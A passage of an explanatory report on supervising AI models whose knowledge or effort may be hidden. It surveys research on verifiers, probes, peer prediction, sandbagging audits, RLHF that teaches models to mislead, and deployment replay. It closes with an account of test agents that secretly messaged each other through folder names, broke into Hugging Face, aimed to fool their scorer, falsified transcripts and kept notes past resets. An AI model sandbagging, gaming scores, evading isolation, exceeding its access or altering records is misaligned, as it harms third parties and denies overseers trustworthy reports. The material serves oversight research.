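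0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71 per cent

The chance that the first passing answer is correct is the same whether it comes on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. If the model is right only 2 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 17 per cent, so a pass is the weakest evidence on the tasks where the overseer most needs help. On two sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they accounted for the harm of accepting bad programs.

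*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, based on a comparison of automatic marking with marking by hand. Automatic marking accepted some solutions that failed on closer inspection, and taking more samples did not close the gap between the two methods. These flawed solutions were more common on harder problems. A firm that bought a proof because its conclusion looked right would face the same risk.

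If no reliable test exists, an overseer can try combining many unreliable judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called Weaver that does this. Llama 3.3 70B gave 100 answers to each question, and 33 other open models scored them. The questions came from a set of mathematics problems and three sets of exam questions. The hardest exam set, GPQA Diamond, covers graduate-level science.

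| How the final answer was chosen | Right, average of four sets | Right, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer of 100 | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% | 43.1% |
| Plain average of ten scoring models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% | 81.0% |

The last row shows the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between that share and a method's score the generation-verification gap. Weaver closed about 79 per cent of the gap left by choosing the most common answer. Self-verification, which relies on repeated checks without using a range of different judges, did slightly worse than taking the first answer.

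Weaver gives more weight to better judges, and it estimates how good each one is almost entirely from how often they agree. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two of them have accuracies *a* and *b*, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement equals (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Say the first and second judges agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 66 per cent, and the second and third 62 per cent. The three differences are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and for the first judge

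(2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

So *a* is 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two judges. The overseer has worked out each judge's accuracy without grading any answers.

The calculation assumes that the judges are right more often than not, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same rates of agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It also fails if the judges are copies that always give the same verdict, because the formula would give them an accuracy of 100 per cent however often they were wrong.

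Real judges fall in between. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more judges helped less and less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a set of competition problems for which few of the 100 answers were right. It also had to be given the right answers to about 1 per cent of the questions to estimate how often the model was correct.

Even so, this is good evidence against the strong form of the claim. On these exams, an overseer who knew almost none of the answers could have found most of them by running one model repeatedly and having other models judge its answers. But the result depends at least as much on the range of judges as on copying, and every question had a short, definite answer, unlike a five-year research plan.

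### Facts that a model holds but never states

Choosing among a model's samples can produce a right answer only if at least one sample is right. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can encode a fact that it does not produce even in 1,000 attempts.

The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if it was missing. They then ranked the answers in several ways, for instance by how likely the model was to produce each one, or by a probe of its internal computations. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer ranked higher.

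One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. The full answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. But the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer.

All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56 per cent of the questions. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. That share falls to 7.2 per cent if it includes only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent.

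By the definition used here, this is withheld knowledge, because the fact is present in the model's computations but missing from its answers. But nothing suggests that the model had a reason to hide who makes a bus. Running it another thousand times would probably not help, and neither would changing its incentives, as the firm might do with a copy that has no proof to deliver.

Asking the model whether a given answer was true did help somewhat. In every setting, this ranked the answers better than the model's probability of producing them did. A copy that checks answers can therefore reveal more than a copy that writes them, provided someone suggests the right answer. For the bus question, though, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" exactly the same score.

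The practical gains were small. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time on average. Taking the most common answer from 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0 per cent, and using the probe to select an answer raised it to 23.7 per cent. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0 per cent.

The probe learned from other questions with known answers, and an overseer would have to supply such questions. Ranking an answer first is also weaker than knowing it, since the probe could sometimes succeed by luck when the samples contained only a few different wrong answers. The researchers did not test larger models because the method takes so much computing power.

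### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

In Azrieli's scheme, a principal who cannot learn the truth pays experts when their reports match. Peer prediction develops this idea. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested a version of it on language models and offers the best evidence that comparing answers can expose a model that is withholding information.

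Several models answer the same question. A separate predictor, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely one model's answer is, then reads another model's answer and estimates again. The second model earns

ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

For example, if a model's answer raises the predictor's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent, the model earns about 1.10. If the answer lowers the estimate from 20 to 10 per cent, the model loses about 0.69. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who has misunderstood it is less able to help predict a right answer. The models' answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including their reasoning, so the predictor saw more than a final figure.

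Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium under some assumptions, including that everyone has the same beliefs about how the answers relate. No model then gains by lying if the others are honest, and no other equilibrium leaves the models better off. The researchers also prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough models and they are drawn from the same varied population. But an answer counts as honest here if the model believes it, so the theorem doesn't protect against a model that is sincerely wrong.

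In their main training experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The scores came from a predictor about one sixtieth of Llama's size, and the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining with a judge model about the same size as Llama.

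Weak predictors often did better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor can work out the answer, while a weak one has to rely on the text it is given, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. In a test with one honest and one deceptive copy of a 3-billion-parameter model, a predictor with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80 per cent of questions. Results varied across pairings of predictor and model, and in one pairing the predictor scored the deceptive copy higher more often than not.

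This is an advance for an overseer facing withheld knowledge, but the method depends on having honest models in the group. With four copies and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more copies were deceptive. A weaker predictor still favoured the honest copies when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. Researchers can instruct one copy to lie and leave the rest honest, whereas if an agent learned in training to hide something, every copy would have the same habit. Qiu and colleagues got similar results with a model that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people, although they tested it alongside honest models.

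Scores also tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. A common misconception could score well under this scheme, because each answer that repeats it helps to predict the others that do.

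### Which errors on page 60 would come to light

The encryption firm could use all of these methods without understanding the proof. Fresh runs would probably expose a one-off mistake, but to catch a misconception that every copy shares, the firm needs a differently trained model or a consequence of the lemma that a computer can test. The firm would still not know how much to trust an approval from both models, because the measured rates of shared error come from trivia and exam questions, not new mathematics.

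If the agent doubts the lemma but says nothing, a probe might detect the doubt, and peer prediction might reward a copy that reports it. But the firm would need old proofs with known errors to train the probe, and at least some honest models to compare the agent with.

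## Experiments on retraining, and what the training signal can carry

Unlike comparing a model's answers, retraining changes the model, and whether the change improves it depends on the judge's scores.

### Retraining when single mistakes are cheap

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) isolates the part of the problem that retraining cannot solve. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. An AI agent that answers routine letters for a gas company might qualify. If it starts promising refunds that don't exist, staff can mark those letters down, and retraining will end the habit before it does much harm. The situation would not be low-stakes if the agent could empty the company's bank account in an afternoon.

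When stakes are low, Christiano argues, nobody has to foresee every situation in which the agent might go wrong. It may do badly for a while when circumstances change, but training on the new cases will correct it. He sets the goal that the agent's total loss, compared with an agent that does what people want, should be at most of the order of

*ρk*√*T*

Here *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining takes effect. Suppose a bad letter costs at most £10 and the agent writes 100 letters before each correction takes effect. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on the total loss is £1 million for a million letters, or £1 per letter, and £10 million for 100 million letters, or 10p per letter. The limit per letter keeps falling because the limit on the total grows more slowly than the number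 of letters.

Mathematical guarantees of this kind cover only simple learning problems, not neural networks. Christiano expects neural networks to behave in much the same way, but he has no proof.

His argument also assumes that somebody can score each decision. He accepts that nobody can do this perfectly, since the best choice may depend on facts that won't come out for years. Because retraining relies on these scores, it should help with only one of the two problems of delegation. Over many proofs, it should stop the encryption firm's agent from skipping checks (case A), but it won't correct an honest mistake that the firm's staff mark as right (case C), because the agent already gets full marks for it.

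Such a situation can still be unsafe when the stakes are low. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in thousands of tiny steps, none of which people understand well enough to object to. A reader who later returned to his post thought that researchers could now "declare victory" over the low-stakes problem. That is plausible for tasks where somebody can tell good work from bad, but experimental results are much more mixed for tasks where nobody can.

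### Restoring a skill that a model hides

To test whether retraining can overcome withheld effort, researchers need a model that can perform better than it does. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a capable model to solve problems properly when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to restore the hidden skill without using the password. They could measure how much of the skill each method recovered by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

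The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining what was wrong with a program. Most of the capable models had about 7 billion parameters.

When answers were several lines long, training on a single good example often restored most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a model can learn so little from a one-letter answer. Examples from one subject usually restored the skill in others too, even when each subject had its own password. But examples from a subject in which the model had never hidden anything did little to restore the skill.

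Poor examples worked less well. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model performed better than Llama but below its own real ability, and adding more examples did not raise it to that level.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the model using only a mark of right or wrong for each of its own attempts, without examples. This recovered most of the skill when the model's visible answers were already fairly good. It worked poorly in mathematics, where the model was imitating such a weak student that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. In one version, each round drew 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time produces about 64 correct solutions per round, but if it is right once in 10,000 attempts, 94 per cent of rounds contain none.

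Real hidden skills may be harder to restore. When the researchers trained small models to hide a skill from the start, instead of adding the habit afterwards, undoing the habit took two to four times as many examples. They also warn that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the examples. In their experiments, the good examples came mostly from GPT-4 or an answer key, so both the training and the final measurement used ground truth.

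*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by turning it into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their ability on some tests. A blue team had to classify each model as sandbagging or honest. It first spent 160 hours without retraining any model and classified one correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it was allowed to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

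Retraining was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so higher scores did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the model had not been underperforming, did not work, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found.

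A principal who only wants the work done may not care why an agent has been skipping checks. The encryption firm can train the agent on a well-checked proof without ever finding out whether it was shirking or hadn't understood what the firm wanted. The reason matters more to somebody deciding whether to trust the agent with other work.

The demonstrations in the contest came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, and every test had clear right answers. The red team made both sandbagging models by training the same Llama model to underperform on purpose. Taylor and colleagues caution that models which learn to sandbag for their own reasons may be harder to restore, and that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended work. Retraining is also harder to apply to such work. To retrain an agent that is holding back on a new security proof, the firm would need a correct piece of work on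 a similar problem, and nobody at the firm can write or recognise one.

### Training on the approval of a judge who can be fooled

Many developers train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied how this training affects a model's accuracy and people's ability to judge it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

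The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model that predicted judgements of arguments about such passages and once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators also relied on simple tests.

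Forty-five people then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
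| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests.

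As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers fooled people far less often. The algorithm could therefore teach the tasks, and the problem was the original training score.

It is less clear whether the trained models' internal computations contained information that their answers were wrong. In earlier work, a model was deliberately trained to write bad programs, and a probe of its internal computations identified those programs almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the programs in this study. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe will reveal when a model's answer is misleading.

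A partial replication casts doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was not given the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, although it could still learn to give answers that sounded right.

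Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward went up. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because human evaluators often have limited information too.

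Neither side disputes that approval can reward misleading work. They disagree about how closely the experiment resembled ordinary training, and the replication makes the experiment's figures for the reading task a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The reward model's ignorance was also easier to fix, like that of the debate judges who could not see the passage, because giving it the text was enough.

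### Why effort moves to what is measured

Economists have a standard explanation for this drift. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an agent with several tasks shifts effort towards those the principal can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to reward hacking, in which AI systems exploit gaps in their scoring.

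In their model, good work has several qualities, and the score covers only some of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide. The principal gives a quality the weight *w*, and the score gives it the weight *r*. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* for a measured quality, and (1 − *λ*)*w* for an unmeasured one

where *λ* is the extent to which the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that if *λ* is above zero, unmeasured qualities never get more effort than the principal would want and typically get less.

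Suppose an agent has 100 hours to spend on a proof. The encryption firm cares equally about clarity and soundness but can score only clarity. Each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, and every *w* and *r* is 1.

| *λ* | Hours on clarity | Hours on soundness | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

The firm can't see the last column, because it includes soundness. It sees only that the proofs are getting clearer.

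Wang and Huang also claim, incorrectly, that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever the score gives it less weight than the principal does. Effort depends on how much weight a quality loses relative to the others. If *λ* is 0.5 and the score gives clarity a weight of only 0.8, the agent still spends 76 hours on it, because soundness has lost even more weight. Their main result still holds, but the index they propose for predicting which qualities a system will neglect needs to be corrected for this.

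They expect the problem to worsen as agents get more tools, because each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If every pair interacts, five tools create 15 things to check and twenty create 210. An evaluator who can run three checks per tool covers all of the 15 but only 29 per cent of the 210. This assumes that each check covers one thing, though a test of the final result sometimes covers many.

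Replay can help here by adding a hidden quality to the score, such as how often the agent checks a lemma, although sham checks remain a problem. In Wang and Huang's model, more effort improves soundness, so the model describes an agent that could find the false lemma if it tried. An agent with a misconception could spend all 100 hours on soundness and still approve page 60.

### Students that outperform their teachers

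A capable model may already understand a task better than the person or system training it. If so, the trainer only needs to indicate which task is wanted, not teach it. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues named this possibility weak-to-strong generalisation. Greenblatt and colleagues think it explains why their locked model outperformed Llama 7B after learning from Llama's answers. Llama's mistakes may have been too hard for the model to copy in full.

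Researchers measure this effect by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

The teacher's score is the weak supervisor's accuracy, the student's score is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's answers, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also be right 60 per cent of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

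Calculating any of these numbers requires ground truth, and the ceiling requires enough of it to train a model. If a teacher is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student agrees with it on only that 60 per cent, while a mimic agrees on all of them. A principal with only the teacher's answers would therefore wrongly rate the mimic higher. Training that follows those answers closely enough will eventually favour the mimic too, so the student's advantage depends on its not learning the teacher's errors too well.

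### Training a model on its own labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without a teacher, called internal coherence maximisation. The model labels a set of examples itself, for instance by marking solutions to arithmetic problems as true or false, and then learns from its own labels.

The method looks for labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels by

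*α* × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. To calculate the first part, the model estimates the probability of each label from all the others, and the method adds up the logarithms. A label to which the model gives a 90 per cent chance contributes −0.11, while one that looks like a coin toss contributes −0.69. The second part counts logical clashes, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true. Without it, the method could score well by marking everything true.

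The search starts with a few examples, typically eight, labelled at random. It then picks another example, has the model predict its label from those already labelled, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early on, to avoid getting stuck. Starting with eight wrong labels did only moderate harm, because the search can correct them later.

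| Task | Accuracy with labels from outside | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (labels from single annotators) | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

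The last task bears most directly on hidden knowledge. Five human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time, so a principal relying on them could neither do the task well nor mark it reliably. If we use their accuracy as the teacher's, the model recovered about 96 per cent of the gap without any teaching. The bloggers had stated their own gender, and the researchers used those statements only to measure the result. Along with the exam results from weak verifiers, this is among the clearest evidence against the strong form of the claim, because retraining drew out an ability that the annotators lacked.

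The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. Another reward model did the scoring, so the comparison depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

The method can find only a concept that the model already uses to make sense of the examples. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, since nothing in the poems pointed to that preference.

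*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that training a model to be more coherent succeeds when what the model learned beforehand is a good approximation of the truth. The training then returns the model to what it had already mostly learned. A misconception that runs through everything a model has learned about a type of lemma would also be coherent, and the model would confidently label every instance of it as true.

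### Harder conditions for training without answers

Most tests of these methods use tidy sets of questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the questions less tidy in three ways. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and aim to generalise to hard ones. They replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a method that needs less computation and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy.

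The researchers first included a feature that stands out more than truth does. In one set of public statements, each statement was true or false and also had a political leaning. When the researchers asked for truth, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Methods also did worse on mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned somebody who agreed with one of the solutions.

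The second change was to make one answer much more common than the other. A company looking for malicious code, for example, will have mostly harmless code to train on, so the researchers used training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe. The third change was to mix in questions with no definite answer. A good method would give confident answers about mathematics and noncommittal ones about political values.

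No method did reliably well under any of the three conditions. Combining several predictors and mixing the two kinds of method each helped somewhat, but neither was reliable.

These tests also relied on ground truth more than the word "unsupervised" suggests. The researchers used correct answers to measure accuracy and, for some of the probes, to decide which end of the scale meant "true" and which layer of the model to read. An overseer without correct answers would have to make those choices some other way, and could not measure the resulting drop in accuracy if they were wrong.

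The encryption firm would face all three difficulties. Nearly all the lemmas in a serious proof are true, so the agent would have few false ones to learn from. A lemma's resemblance to a well-known theorem may stand out more than its correctness. The agent may also be unable to settle some of the lemmas. If the firm trained the agent on its own labels, the agent might learn to recognise sound lemmas, or it might learn to recognise only familiar-looking ones. Either way, it would give the same answers on most of the 100 pages.

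## What replays and records show about AI systems at work

The researchers in these experiments nearly always had an answer key to check their results against. People who oversee AI systems at work rarely have one, but they have stored conversations and logs of what the systems did. OpenAI has replayed such records to predict how new models will behave, and outside investigators have used them to reconstruct an attack by AI agents.

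### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before releasing a model, OpenAI can take recent conversations with an older model and replace the older model's reply with one written by the new model. It calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method and test its forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers pick users' messages at random from ChatGPT conversations and keep everything up to each message. The new model replies, and another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, they run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

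One study of replay analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. They also compared replay with an existing OpenAI test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the existing test in 7.

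A much simpler forecast, that nothing would change from one model to the next, was harder to beat. Replay did better than this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and a preregistered statistical test found no overall advantage. Replay had a clearer advantage when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better in 8 of those 11 categories.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A faithful replay should reproduce the original rate, so any difference must come from the replay itself, for instance from a tool that responds differently the second time. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. Without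 them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Anyone who replays an agent could run the same check before relying on the results.

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step may depend on a website that has changed or a file that no longer exists. Williams and colleagues report promising results with simulated tools, but their main forecasts cover single replies in ChatGPT and leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something once in a million replies, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 replays will include no examples of it.

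Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI tried this by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its own models. Williams and colleagues found the forecasts weaker but still informative. One likely problem is that people's uses for these systems have changed since those conversations took place.

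All of this helps with hidden action. The 20 categories cover forbidden content and misconduct, which a checker can often recognise from the conversation alone. They do not cover honest mistakes about medicine or mathematics, which a checker can recognise only if it has the right answer.

OpenAI uses AI judges to search stored conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, and to check whether the model caused the change. This can uncover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. But patients have no reason to be annoyed by a wrong diagnosis if they believe it, so this method will also tend to miss failures in credence goods.

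### Whether models recognise the replay

The formal models of testing showed that a misaligned agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Replays of real conversations seem to give much less away than conventional tests. Williams and colleagues found that models took replays for tests about as often as they took real conversations for tests, and far less often than they recognised conventional tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 2 per cent of real conversations and 2 per cent of replays. Its suspicions then don't help it to tell the two apart. If it recognises 80 per cent of conventional tests, it could behave well in most of those and differently with real users. (These percentages are illustrative.)

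The result makes sense, because real people wrote the messages the model was replying to. It may not carry over to agents that work for hours with many tools. To replay those, a developer has to imitate the tools, and a poor imitation could reveal to the agent that the task isn't real.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

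The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters called the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they discovered they could leave messages in the folder names of a shared software store. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

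The investigators could follow the attack almost hour by hour from these messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in.

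The transcripts also contained evidence of the agents' motives. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, hoping to learn how to fool it. Eighty-nine were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An AI system classified these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

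Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited their actions on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

This is the best-documented large case of hidden action by AI agents, and the investigators solved most of it from records alone. They could not replay most of the agents, because about 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. With access to the model, they could have returned an agent to the moment before it joined the attack and told it that its task was solvable, or that nobody would read its transcript. Seeing whether it still joined would have tested its motives. Instead,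 they had to rely mainly on the reasons that agents wrote down.

The records took a lot of work to assemble. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. To check how complete it was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace who had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a particular agent.

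OpenAI supplied all the data, set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Agents that alter the record or outlast a reset

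The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. An agent could make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found such falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total.

All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to fool the scorer and rarely considered hiding from people. Even so, the falsified transcripts show a weakness in using records to deal with hidden action. An agent that can alter the records can mislead its overseer, just as a mechanic can show a car owner an old part from another car. The overseer needs records that the agent cannot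 change.

The incident also shows how a reset can fail. The agents' working environments sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased recent transcript entries and the agent's memory of them, but messages on the shared board survived. Some agents began backing up their notes there, and one later found messages it had written but could not remember. The formal models of testing assume that a reset agent starts afresh. To meet that assumption, a developer has to clear every place where the agent could have left a note.

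Clearing those places once may not be enough. OpenAI had replaced the shared software store on 6 July, which deleted an earlier message board, but agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. The same problem could undermine methods that question copies separately, since they depend on the copies being unable to communicate.

### A mistake that hundreds of copies shared

No amount of copying corrected the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw.

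As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. So the agents were unknowingly trying to fool a check that did not exist, and the same mistake was behind much of their reason for attacking Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents shared this false belief, but nearly all were copies of one model and many relied on the same paper, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right. The investigators could identify the mistake because OpenAI knew how its own scoring worked.

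The agents did correct mistakes whose consequences they could observe. One announced that the crashes followed a regular pattern and predicted when the next wave would come. The wave did not come when predicted, and other agents soon rejected the theory. The agents had no such feedback about the scorer, because an agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer. Some agents set up scripts to send back information about the scorer after they stopped, but the most successful script revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

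Expert work often gives as little feedback. If an agent wrongly approves a lemma in a security proof, years may pass before somebody breaks the protocol.

### When the investigators could not check their own assistants

The investigation produced a second example of work that is hard to check. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they had AI agents search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and write up the results. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

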